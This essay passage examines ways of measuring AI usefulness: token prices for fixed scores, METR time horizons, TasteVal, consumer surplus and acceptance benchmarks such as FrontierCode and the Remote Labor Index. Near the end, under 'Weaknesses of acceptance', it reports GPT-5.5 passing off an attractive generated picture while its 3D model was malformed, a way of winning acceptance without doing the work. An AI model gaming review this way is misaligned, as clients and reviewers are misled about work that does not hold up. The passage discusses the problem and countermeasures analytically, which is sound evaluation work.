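A tester can set a target score and track the price of reaching it, instead of fixing the budget. The research organisation Epoch AI did this for six benchmarks. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 a year. If the price kept falling at that rate, work that costs $100 today would cost $2.50 in a year and about six cents in two. For other scores and benchmarks, the annual factor ranged from 9 to 900.

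Epoch AI dates these data from April 2023 to March 2025, so they don't cover the latest models. It also warned that the fastest declines were recent and might not last. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) summarises a later Epoch analysis using FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark. A newer model used 5 million tokens to match the 27 percent score of a model from eight months earlier, which had needed nearly ten times as many.

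The original figures are prices per token, not per answer. If the price per token falls 40-fold but a newer model writes ten times as many tokens, each answer becomes only four times cheaper. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that AI progress increasingly depends on long, costly reasoning, which users pay for every time. According to a later Epoch AI article, these costs can be significant at first but probably don't persist, because the price of any given capability falls so quickly.

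Both may be right, because new capabilities are expensive and old ones get cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) finds that a fixed level of capability becomes much cheaper over time, while reaching the best available performance continues to require higher spending. The price of a fixed score therefore shows how fast existing capabilities become widely affordable. It can't show that a capability is new, because a problem that no earlier model could solve has no earlier price.

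These comparisons use an older model's score as the threshold, so they involve no group of people. Contamination is a serious problem, though, because a small model can match a large one cheaply if its training data included the test questions. The price also omits the cost of review, so a 40-fold fall in the price of the publisher's drafts, from $5 to 12.5 cents, would only lower the cost of an accepted novel from $27,500 to about $25,060.

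### Time horizons

METR's time horizon compares AI with people by their working time instead of their rank. METR pays skilled people to do a set of mostly software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a task takes people, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50 percent, so h is the time horizon. With h = 8 hours and β = 1, a model succeeds at 89 percent of one-hour tasks, 50 percent of eight-hour tasks and 20 percent of 32-hour tasks. Its horizon for 80 percent success is two hours.

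METR (2026) found that the longest horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In March, Cotra reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, compared with about five hours for Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier. A 12-hour horizon means that the model succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours, not that the model itself works for that long. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), using tasks that take people far longer. They found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

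Adding entrants to a pool doesn't change a model's time horizon, and a million copies of a model have the same horizon as one. The horizon does depend on which people METR timed. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people who failed at a task raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, so the trend is much more trustworthy than any one model's horizon.

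Multiplying a task's human completion time by the same factor also doesn't always add the same difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people half an hour were barely harder for the AI systems than those that take two minutes, but difficulty rose steadily after that. A tenfold increase in the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Exponential growth in the horizon doesn't show that the underlying ability grew at a constant rate.

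Saturation, when a system solves nearly everything in a test, has been a recurring problem. Cotra gives a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours for the horizon of Opus 4.6. The task set then in use had few very long tasks, and METR had often guessed how long those would take people. Adding more is hard. Having two people each complete 50 new 32-hour tasks, just to time them, would take 3,200 hours and cost about $384,000 at $120 an hour.

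Horizon estimates also depend on the choice of curve. According to a March analysis by METR (2026), reasonable alternatives would lower recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 35 percent and raise their 80 percent horizons by up to 100 percent. About 15 percent of the tasks then in use were public, so some of them could have been in the models' training data.

A larger concern is that the horizons may not apply to work that a program can't grade. METR's November update also included tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America reports that models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But their test designs have improved, from "clearly below the bar" a year ago to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5.

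*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's horizon for its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap is a good reason not to assume that a model with a 12-hour horizon can do 12 hours of work in any office job. It is weaker evidence against METR's own measurements, which Naam accepts as a measure of benchmark performance.

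The time horizon also leaves out the cost of reviewing results. At 50 percent success, someone has to find out which half are wrong. Even if generation is free, the break-even rule above means that the model saves money only if reviewing an attempt costs less than half of what a person would charge for the task. For a 12-hour task, that means less than six hours of review at the same hourly rate. Testers can easily report review time alongside the horizon, which would make the result much more useful to employers.

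### Research per hour of computing

Experiments require substantial computing even when ideas take almost no effort to produce, so a measure of research ability can count results per unit of computing used for experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) does this for eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data. The model being tested proposes an experiment, and a separate coding agent, the same one for every model, runs it on a single H100 processor. The model then reads the results and proposes another, continuing until it has used 40 hours of processor time.

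Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each task, and the best attempt at each task became the baseline. If an expert needs 40 hours to reach a score and a model needs 20, the model has a compute multiplier of 2. Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a plausible range from 1.15 to 4.37. The best multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

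The quality of the final results grew more steadily, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. One likely reason for the difference is that experts make most of their progress early and then improve slowly. A model whose results are only a little better can therefore pass the expert's final score much sooner, which gives it a large multiplier.

*TasteVal* still uses experts for its baseline, and its scoring favors them. The human score is the best of about three attempts, while a model's score is the average of six runs. On a bell curve, the best of three lies about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, so Opus 5.5 had to beat a best human attempt with its average run. The comparison becomes less informative once models pass the experts' best score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare new models with an earlier AI model and convert the result into human units.

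The multiplier counts processor time but not the tokens a model uses to think. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert attempt, which would pay for 32 runs. When Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Opus 5.0, think longer between experiments, its multiplier rose 1.38-fold for 53 percent more money, though that gain could be chance. Leaving tokens out makes sense for a laboratory that is short of processors, but not for one that is short of money.

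The tasks also come with a quick and accurate score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the size of the drop, and the experts used for comparison had seen the scores. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret to prevent contamination, so outsiders can't judge how realistic they are.

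Jaffe and Sherburn labelled 540 of the models' submissions and found none with a component that was new to the literature. The human experts produced none either, so this result doesn't distinguish the models from the experts. In the transcripts they reviewed, the strongest experts first measured how much results varied by chance and ignored any improvement smaller than that, while the model Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. Both the experts and the models received a problem that somebody else had chosen, so *TasteVal* doesn't measure the ability to recognise which problems are worth solving.

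## Can usefulness be measured without relying on scarcity?

A task can be difficult, or take a person many hours, without being worth much to anyone. We usually judge what something is worth by what people pay for it, but price also depends on scarcity. Water is far more useful than diamonds, but it is far cheaper because there is so much more of it. If we measured usefulness by price or revenue, a technology that made a valuable service abundant would seem to destroy most of the service's value.

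Price can quickly become more important in the market for freelance work. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA, who followed 49,610 freelancers on the hiring site Upwork from January 2021 to March 2026. After ChatGPT's release, demand fell by about 7 percent in the work most exposed to language models and shifted towards cheaper freelancers. A freelancer's profile, education, job history and ratings together became about 7.8 percent less useful for predicting who got hired, while the hourly rate became more useful. Presumably clients saw less reason to pay for a strong record once weaker freelancers could use AI too. But these figures don't show that the work became less useful to clients.

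### The price of light

In "Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?" (1996), the economist William Nordhaus worked out the price of light itself, rather than that of candles, lamp oil or electricity. In 1800, a person had to work more than five hours to buy 1,000 lumen-hours of light from tallow candles, about what a 75-watt bulb gives in an hour. In 1992, the same amount of light from a compact fluorescent lamp took less than half a second of work. Conventional price indexes missed most of this fall because they tracked the price of each fuel and left out the gain when households switched to a better one. Nordhaus estimated that they overstated the price of light by a factor of roughly a thousand.

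The economists Roger Fouquet and Peter Pearson later estimated that in the United Kingdom, the price of light fell to about a three-thousandth of its 1800 level by 2000, while each person used about 6,500 times as much. Spending on light per person therefore only about doubled, and average income rose fifteenfold, so light's share of income fell to about a seventh of its earlier level. By that measure, light mattered less in 2000, when people could light a whole house all evening, than in 1800, when most people couldn't.

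The price of an AI model's tokens can mislead in the same way as the price of lamp oil. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 costs half as much per token as its Fable 5.2. But Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that on one programming benchmark, Opus 5.5 at its highest setting cost $12.82 a task, while Fable 5.2 got nearly the same score for $6.72.

Revenue is also a poor guide to usefulness. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, down from $10 and $50 for the previous version. A customer who buys the same number of tokens now gets a better model, while Anthropic receives 20 percent less revenue.

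### Quality-adjusted prices and consumer surplus

A quality-adjusted price index tracks what it costs to get the same benefit, whatever product provides it. Suppose a translator charges $200 to translate a product manual, and an AI system later does it for $10. If the AI translation is just as good, the index falls from 100 to 5. If customers find it only 80 percent as useful, the equivalent of one human translation costs $12.50, and the index falls to 6.25.

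Sellers' annual revenue falls from $200,000 to $60,000. The same figures can be used to estimate the change in consumer surplus, which is what buyers gain beyond the price they pay. If the translations are equally good, the companies that already ordered save $190 each, or $190,000 in total. The 5,000 new orders come from companies that would have paid between $10 and $200. If those amounts are spread evenly over the range, the average new order brings a gain of $95, or $475,000 in total. Buyers therefore gain $665,000 in a year, far more than the $140,000 in revenue that sellers lose.

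Consumer surplus is much closer to usefulness than revenue, but it is harder to measure. Nobody observes what the 5,000 new customers would have paid, so economists have to assume a model of demand, as Reimers and Waldfogel did for books. Willingness to pay also depends on wealth. A poor clinic may be able to offer only a few dollars for a translated safety manual that would save lives. Somebody also has to judge whether the AI translation is 80 percent as useful as the human one, or useful at all.

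### Would the person who needs the work accept it?

Some newer benchmarks try to make that judgement the way a customer would. FrontierCode, from the coding company Cognition, tests AI against a decision software maintainers make every day, whether to merge a proposed change into their project. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing FrontierCode* that more than 20 open-source maintainers created the tasks, spending over 40 hours on each. The maintainers wrote "blockers", requirements a change must meet before they would merge it, and further quality criteria. Software tests and a language model apply the criteria to each AI-written change. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, it scores the weighted share of criteria it meets.

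In one task, the model had to send every warning in a program through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line of a long warning through the function and printed the remaining lines directly. The program behaved correctly, but a later change to the function would affect only the first line of that warning. Opus 4.8 failed a blocker and scored zero.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version with larger tasks, more projects and shorter instructions than most coding benchmarks give. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 percent, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 42.8 and Gemini 4 Carbon at 41.1, although Carbon ran at a lower effort setting. The score combines the share of changes that clear every blocker with the share of criteria those changes meet, so it isn't the share that maintainers would merge. For example, if 60 percent of changes clear every blocker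 and meet 82 percent of the criteria on average, the score is about 49. At least 49.1 percent of Fable's changes must have cleared the blockers, since no change can score above 100. The benchmark doesn't include the maintainer's own review of each change or the time it takes, and it doesn't measure whether the code is still easy to work with a year later.

The *Remote Labor Index* (RLI; Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range of work, including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. It contains 240 past projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork, each with the client's brief and the professional's finished work. Half cost $200 or less, and the median project took 11.5 hours. Three trained evaluators compare an AI's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it.

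The best agent passed on 2.5 percent of projects in 2025. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports that Fable 5 passed on 38 projects, or 15.8 percent, the highest score as of July 2026. That count gives a plausible range of about 12 to 21 percent, and newer models probably do better. The models' success rates did not fall on projects that took people longer, so a time horizon would describe these results poorly.

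Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* excludes physical work, projects that need contact with the client, and work whose results take a long time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. Its evaluators have no stake in the projects, so a real client might be stricter, or might accept a rougher drawing for a tenth of the price.

RLI's "dollars earned" measure depends on scarcity, because it credits an AI with whatever the freelancer charged. A logo still counts for its old price even if logos now cost almost nothing. A second measure, "autoflation", is a price index for the fixed set of projects:

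autoflation = 1 − Σ min(H, A) / Σ H

H is what the freelancer charged for a project, and A is the cost of the cheapest acceptable AI version, which counts as infinite if no AI succeeds. If three projects cost $1,000, $200 and $100, and AI can do only the second, for $20, AI cuts the total from $1,300 to $1,120, or by 14 percent. This measure is closer to Nordhaus's price of light, but it leaves out what a client would spend on failed attempts at the other two projects and on discovering the failures.

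OpenAI's GDPval consists of shorter professional tasks from 44 occupations. People from the same occupation compare the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. When OpenAI released it in 2025, the best model matched or beat the professional on just under half of the tasks. A later variant, GDPval-AA v2, uses Elo ratings, which are calculated by comparing pairs of results. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* gives Opus 5 a rating of 1861, more than 100 points above Fable 5. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64 percent of comparisons. These ratings are norm-referenced, so they show which model's work the judges preferred but not whether a client would accept the work of either model.

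Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on RLI and GDPval to go along with real usefulness. But the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, they note, so a high score wouldn't mean that AI could take over a whole job. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, came closer to testing a real job by giving AI models tasks that Epoch AI's own staff regularly do, such as graphic design and planning research. Graded by the standards they expect of people, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra averaged 65 percent. These judges come closest to having to rely on the work themselves, but they represent only one small research organisation.

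### Scarce reviewers

All of these benchmarks depend on skilled people, either to judge the work or to write the criteria. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) argues that such people are becoming the scarce input in measuring AI. It treats a benchmark score as a model's true quality plus a bias and some noise, and divides the noise by the benchmark's validity, so the noise doubles if validity halves. Questions that every leading model can answer, or that none can, don't help to tell the models apart. The informative questions are close to the limit of what models can do, and as that limit rises, fewer experts can write them.

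Esposito and Zhang's evidence comes from more than 1,000 professionals on micro1, a platform that supplies experts for AI training and evaluation. On average, they earned about 15 to 25 percent more per hour there than in their main jobs. Those with the scarcest credentials and hardest tasks earned 35 to 50 percent more. Price is an appropriate measure here because Esposito and Zhang want to show scarcity. But a premium of 50 percent is moderate, and some of it may compensate for irregular work. The figures also don't show that the shortage is getting worse. The paper is mainly about writing hard questions, and it only briefly discusses reviewing AI output, which it treats as an expensive substitute for good benchmarks.

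FrontierCode partly supports the argument. At 40 hours per task, the 150 tasks in its first version took at least 6,000 hours of maintainers' time, and Cognition released a harder version less than five months later. But once maintainers have written the criteria, Cognition can grade any number of code changes without their help. RLI needs human evaluators for every new model. They take 11.4 minutes on average to judge a project, so three judgements on each of 240 projects take about 137 hours per model. At that rate, 6,000 hours would be enough to judge about 44 models. The same amount of expert time can therefore evaluate much more work when experts can turn their standards into tests, as they can for much of programming but not for the look of an animated advertisement.

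If automated graders were as good as people, reviewers would not be scarce at all. The Center for AI Safety built one for RLI that opens the files in real applications and decides whether a client would accept them. The team adjusted its threshold to match human judgements of four earlier models, which had passed 3.3 percent of the time, and then tried it on two newer ones:

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the automated judge |
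|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

People rejected at least 65 percent of the GPT-5.5 work that the automated judge approved, and at least 56 percent of the Opus 4.8 work. These minimums assume that the judge accepted everything people accepted. The judge still ranked the models almost as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval came closer to human judgement, agreeing with experts about five percentage points less often than experts agreed with each other.

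An automated grader can therefore rank models long before it can determine whether their work is good enough to use. The Center for AI Safety thinks its judge failed because checking a project requires operating professional software, which AI agents still do poorly. If that is right, better agents will also be better judges, and the shortage of reviewers may ease for this kind of work.

### Value per hour of reviewer attention

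If generating work is almost free and reviewing it is not, a sensible measure of an AI system is how much value it yields for each hour that people spend reviewing its work:

value per reviewer hour = (value of accepted work − cost of all attempts − losses from bad work accepted) / hours of review

"Value" here means what the user gains over the next best option, so work that nobody needed adds nothing, however much a freelancer would have charged for it. This measure suits an organisation that can't easily find more reviewers, whereas the cost per accepted output counts review as one more expense. An uplift trial can measure the user's gain more directly but takes months.

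In RLI's first results, the agent Manus made 240 attempts and completed six projects, for which freelancers had charged $1,720 in total. If the clients would otherwise have paid that amount, and one person reviews each attempt for 11.4 minutes, the review takes 45.6 hours and the value is about $38 per hour of review, before the cost of the attempts. With three reviewers per project, as in the benchmark, it is about $13. The client would lose money if Manus spent more than $7.17 on an average attempt, and the testers allowed it to spend up to $30.

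If Fable 5's 38 accepted projects were worth as much on average as Manus's six, they would bring in about $10,900, or $239 per hour of review. The break-even cost would rise to about $45 per attempt. The testers allowed Fable 5 up to $150, so although it is a much better model, it still might not pay for itself if a client gave it every project.

The client could do much better by choosing what to delegate. If all 38 successes came from 80 projects of kinds AI usually handles well, such as audio editing and report writing, the review would take about 15 hours and yield about $717 per hour. Asking for ten versions of each project would lower the value per hour of review unless the best version was worth far more than the first, or a reliable program could check them for the client.

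### Weaknesses of acceptance

Acceptance standards can change between versions of a benchmark. Opus 5.5 scored 54.6 percent on FrontierCode 1.1 and 45.5 percent on version 2.0, because Cognition had added more requirements and chosen larger tasks. Anyone who didn't know this would think the model had got worse. Cognition also has a conflict of interest, because it sells a coding model, SWE-2. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports that the model scored 50.0 percent on version 1.1, within a point of Fable 5.1. On version 2.0, SWE-2 scored 23.9 percent and fell from third to sixth among the eight models Cognition compared, so the stricter standard doesn't seem designed to favor it.

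An organisation can check whether tired reviewers have begun to accept weaker work by mixing in older work with known verdicts and seeing whether the reviewers reach the same decisions. But the original verdicts can also be wrong. In 80 percent of FrontierCode 2.0's tasks, the reference solution differs from the one in the original project, and a Cognition audit found a security flaw in one of the original solutions.

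A system can also learn to win acceptance without doing the work. For one RLI project, a client needed a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed. A reviewer who looked only at the picture might well have accepted it. Cognition tries to prevent this by having each task's creators write deliberately bad solutions that might pass, then tighten the criteria.

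Counting value per reviewer hour makes this problem worse if nobody checks the accepted work later, because hasty review looks efficient. Suppose a reviewer spends ten hours accepting 100 pieces of good work worth $100 each, which is $1,000 per hour. If the reviewer spends only five hours, the figure appears to double to $2,000. But if five of the 100 pieces are now faulty, and each is worth nothing and causes $1,500 of damage, the true figure is $400. The damage may take months to appear, so an organisation would need to audit a random sample of accepted work before trusting the number.

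Value that arrives late is the hardest to measure. Aaronson knew of no direct practical implications of OpenAI's October proofs, so a reviewer who had to put a dollar value on them that month would have valued most of them at almost nothing. The organisation could revise the values as people found uses for the results, but it has to decide what to fund before then, and a measure based on today's users will favour work that becomes useful quickly. For basic research, a list of important problems that experts drew up in advance is probably a better guide than value per reviewer hour.
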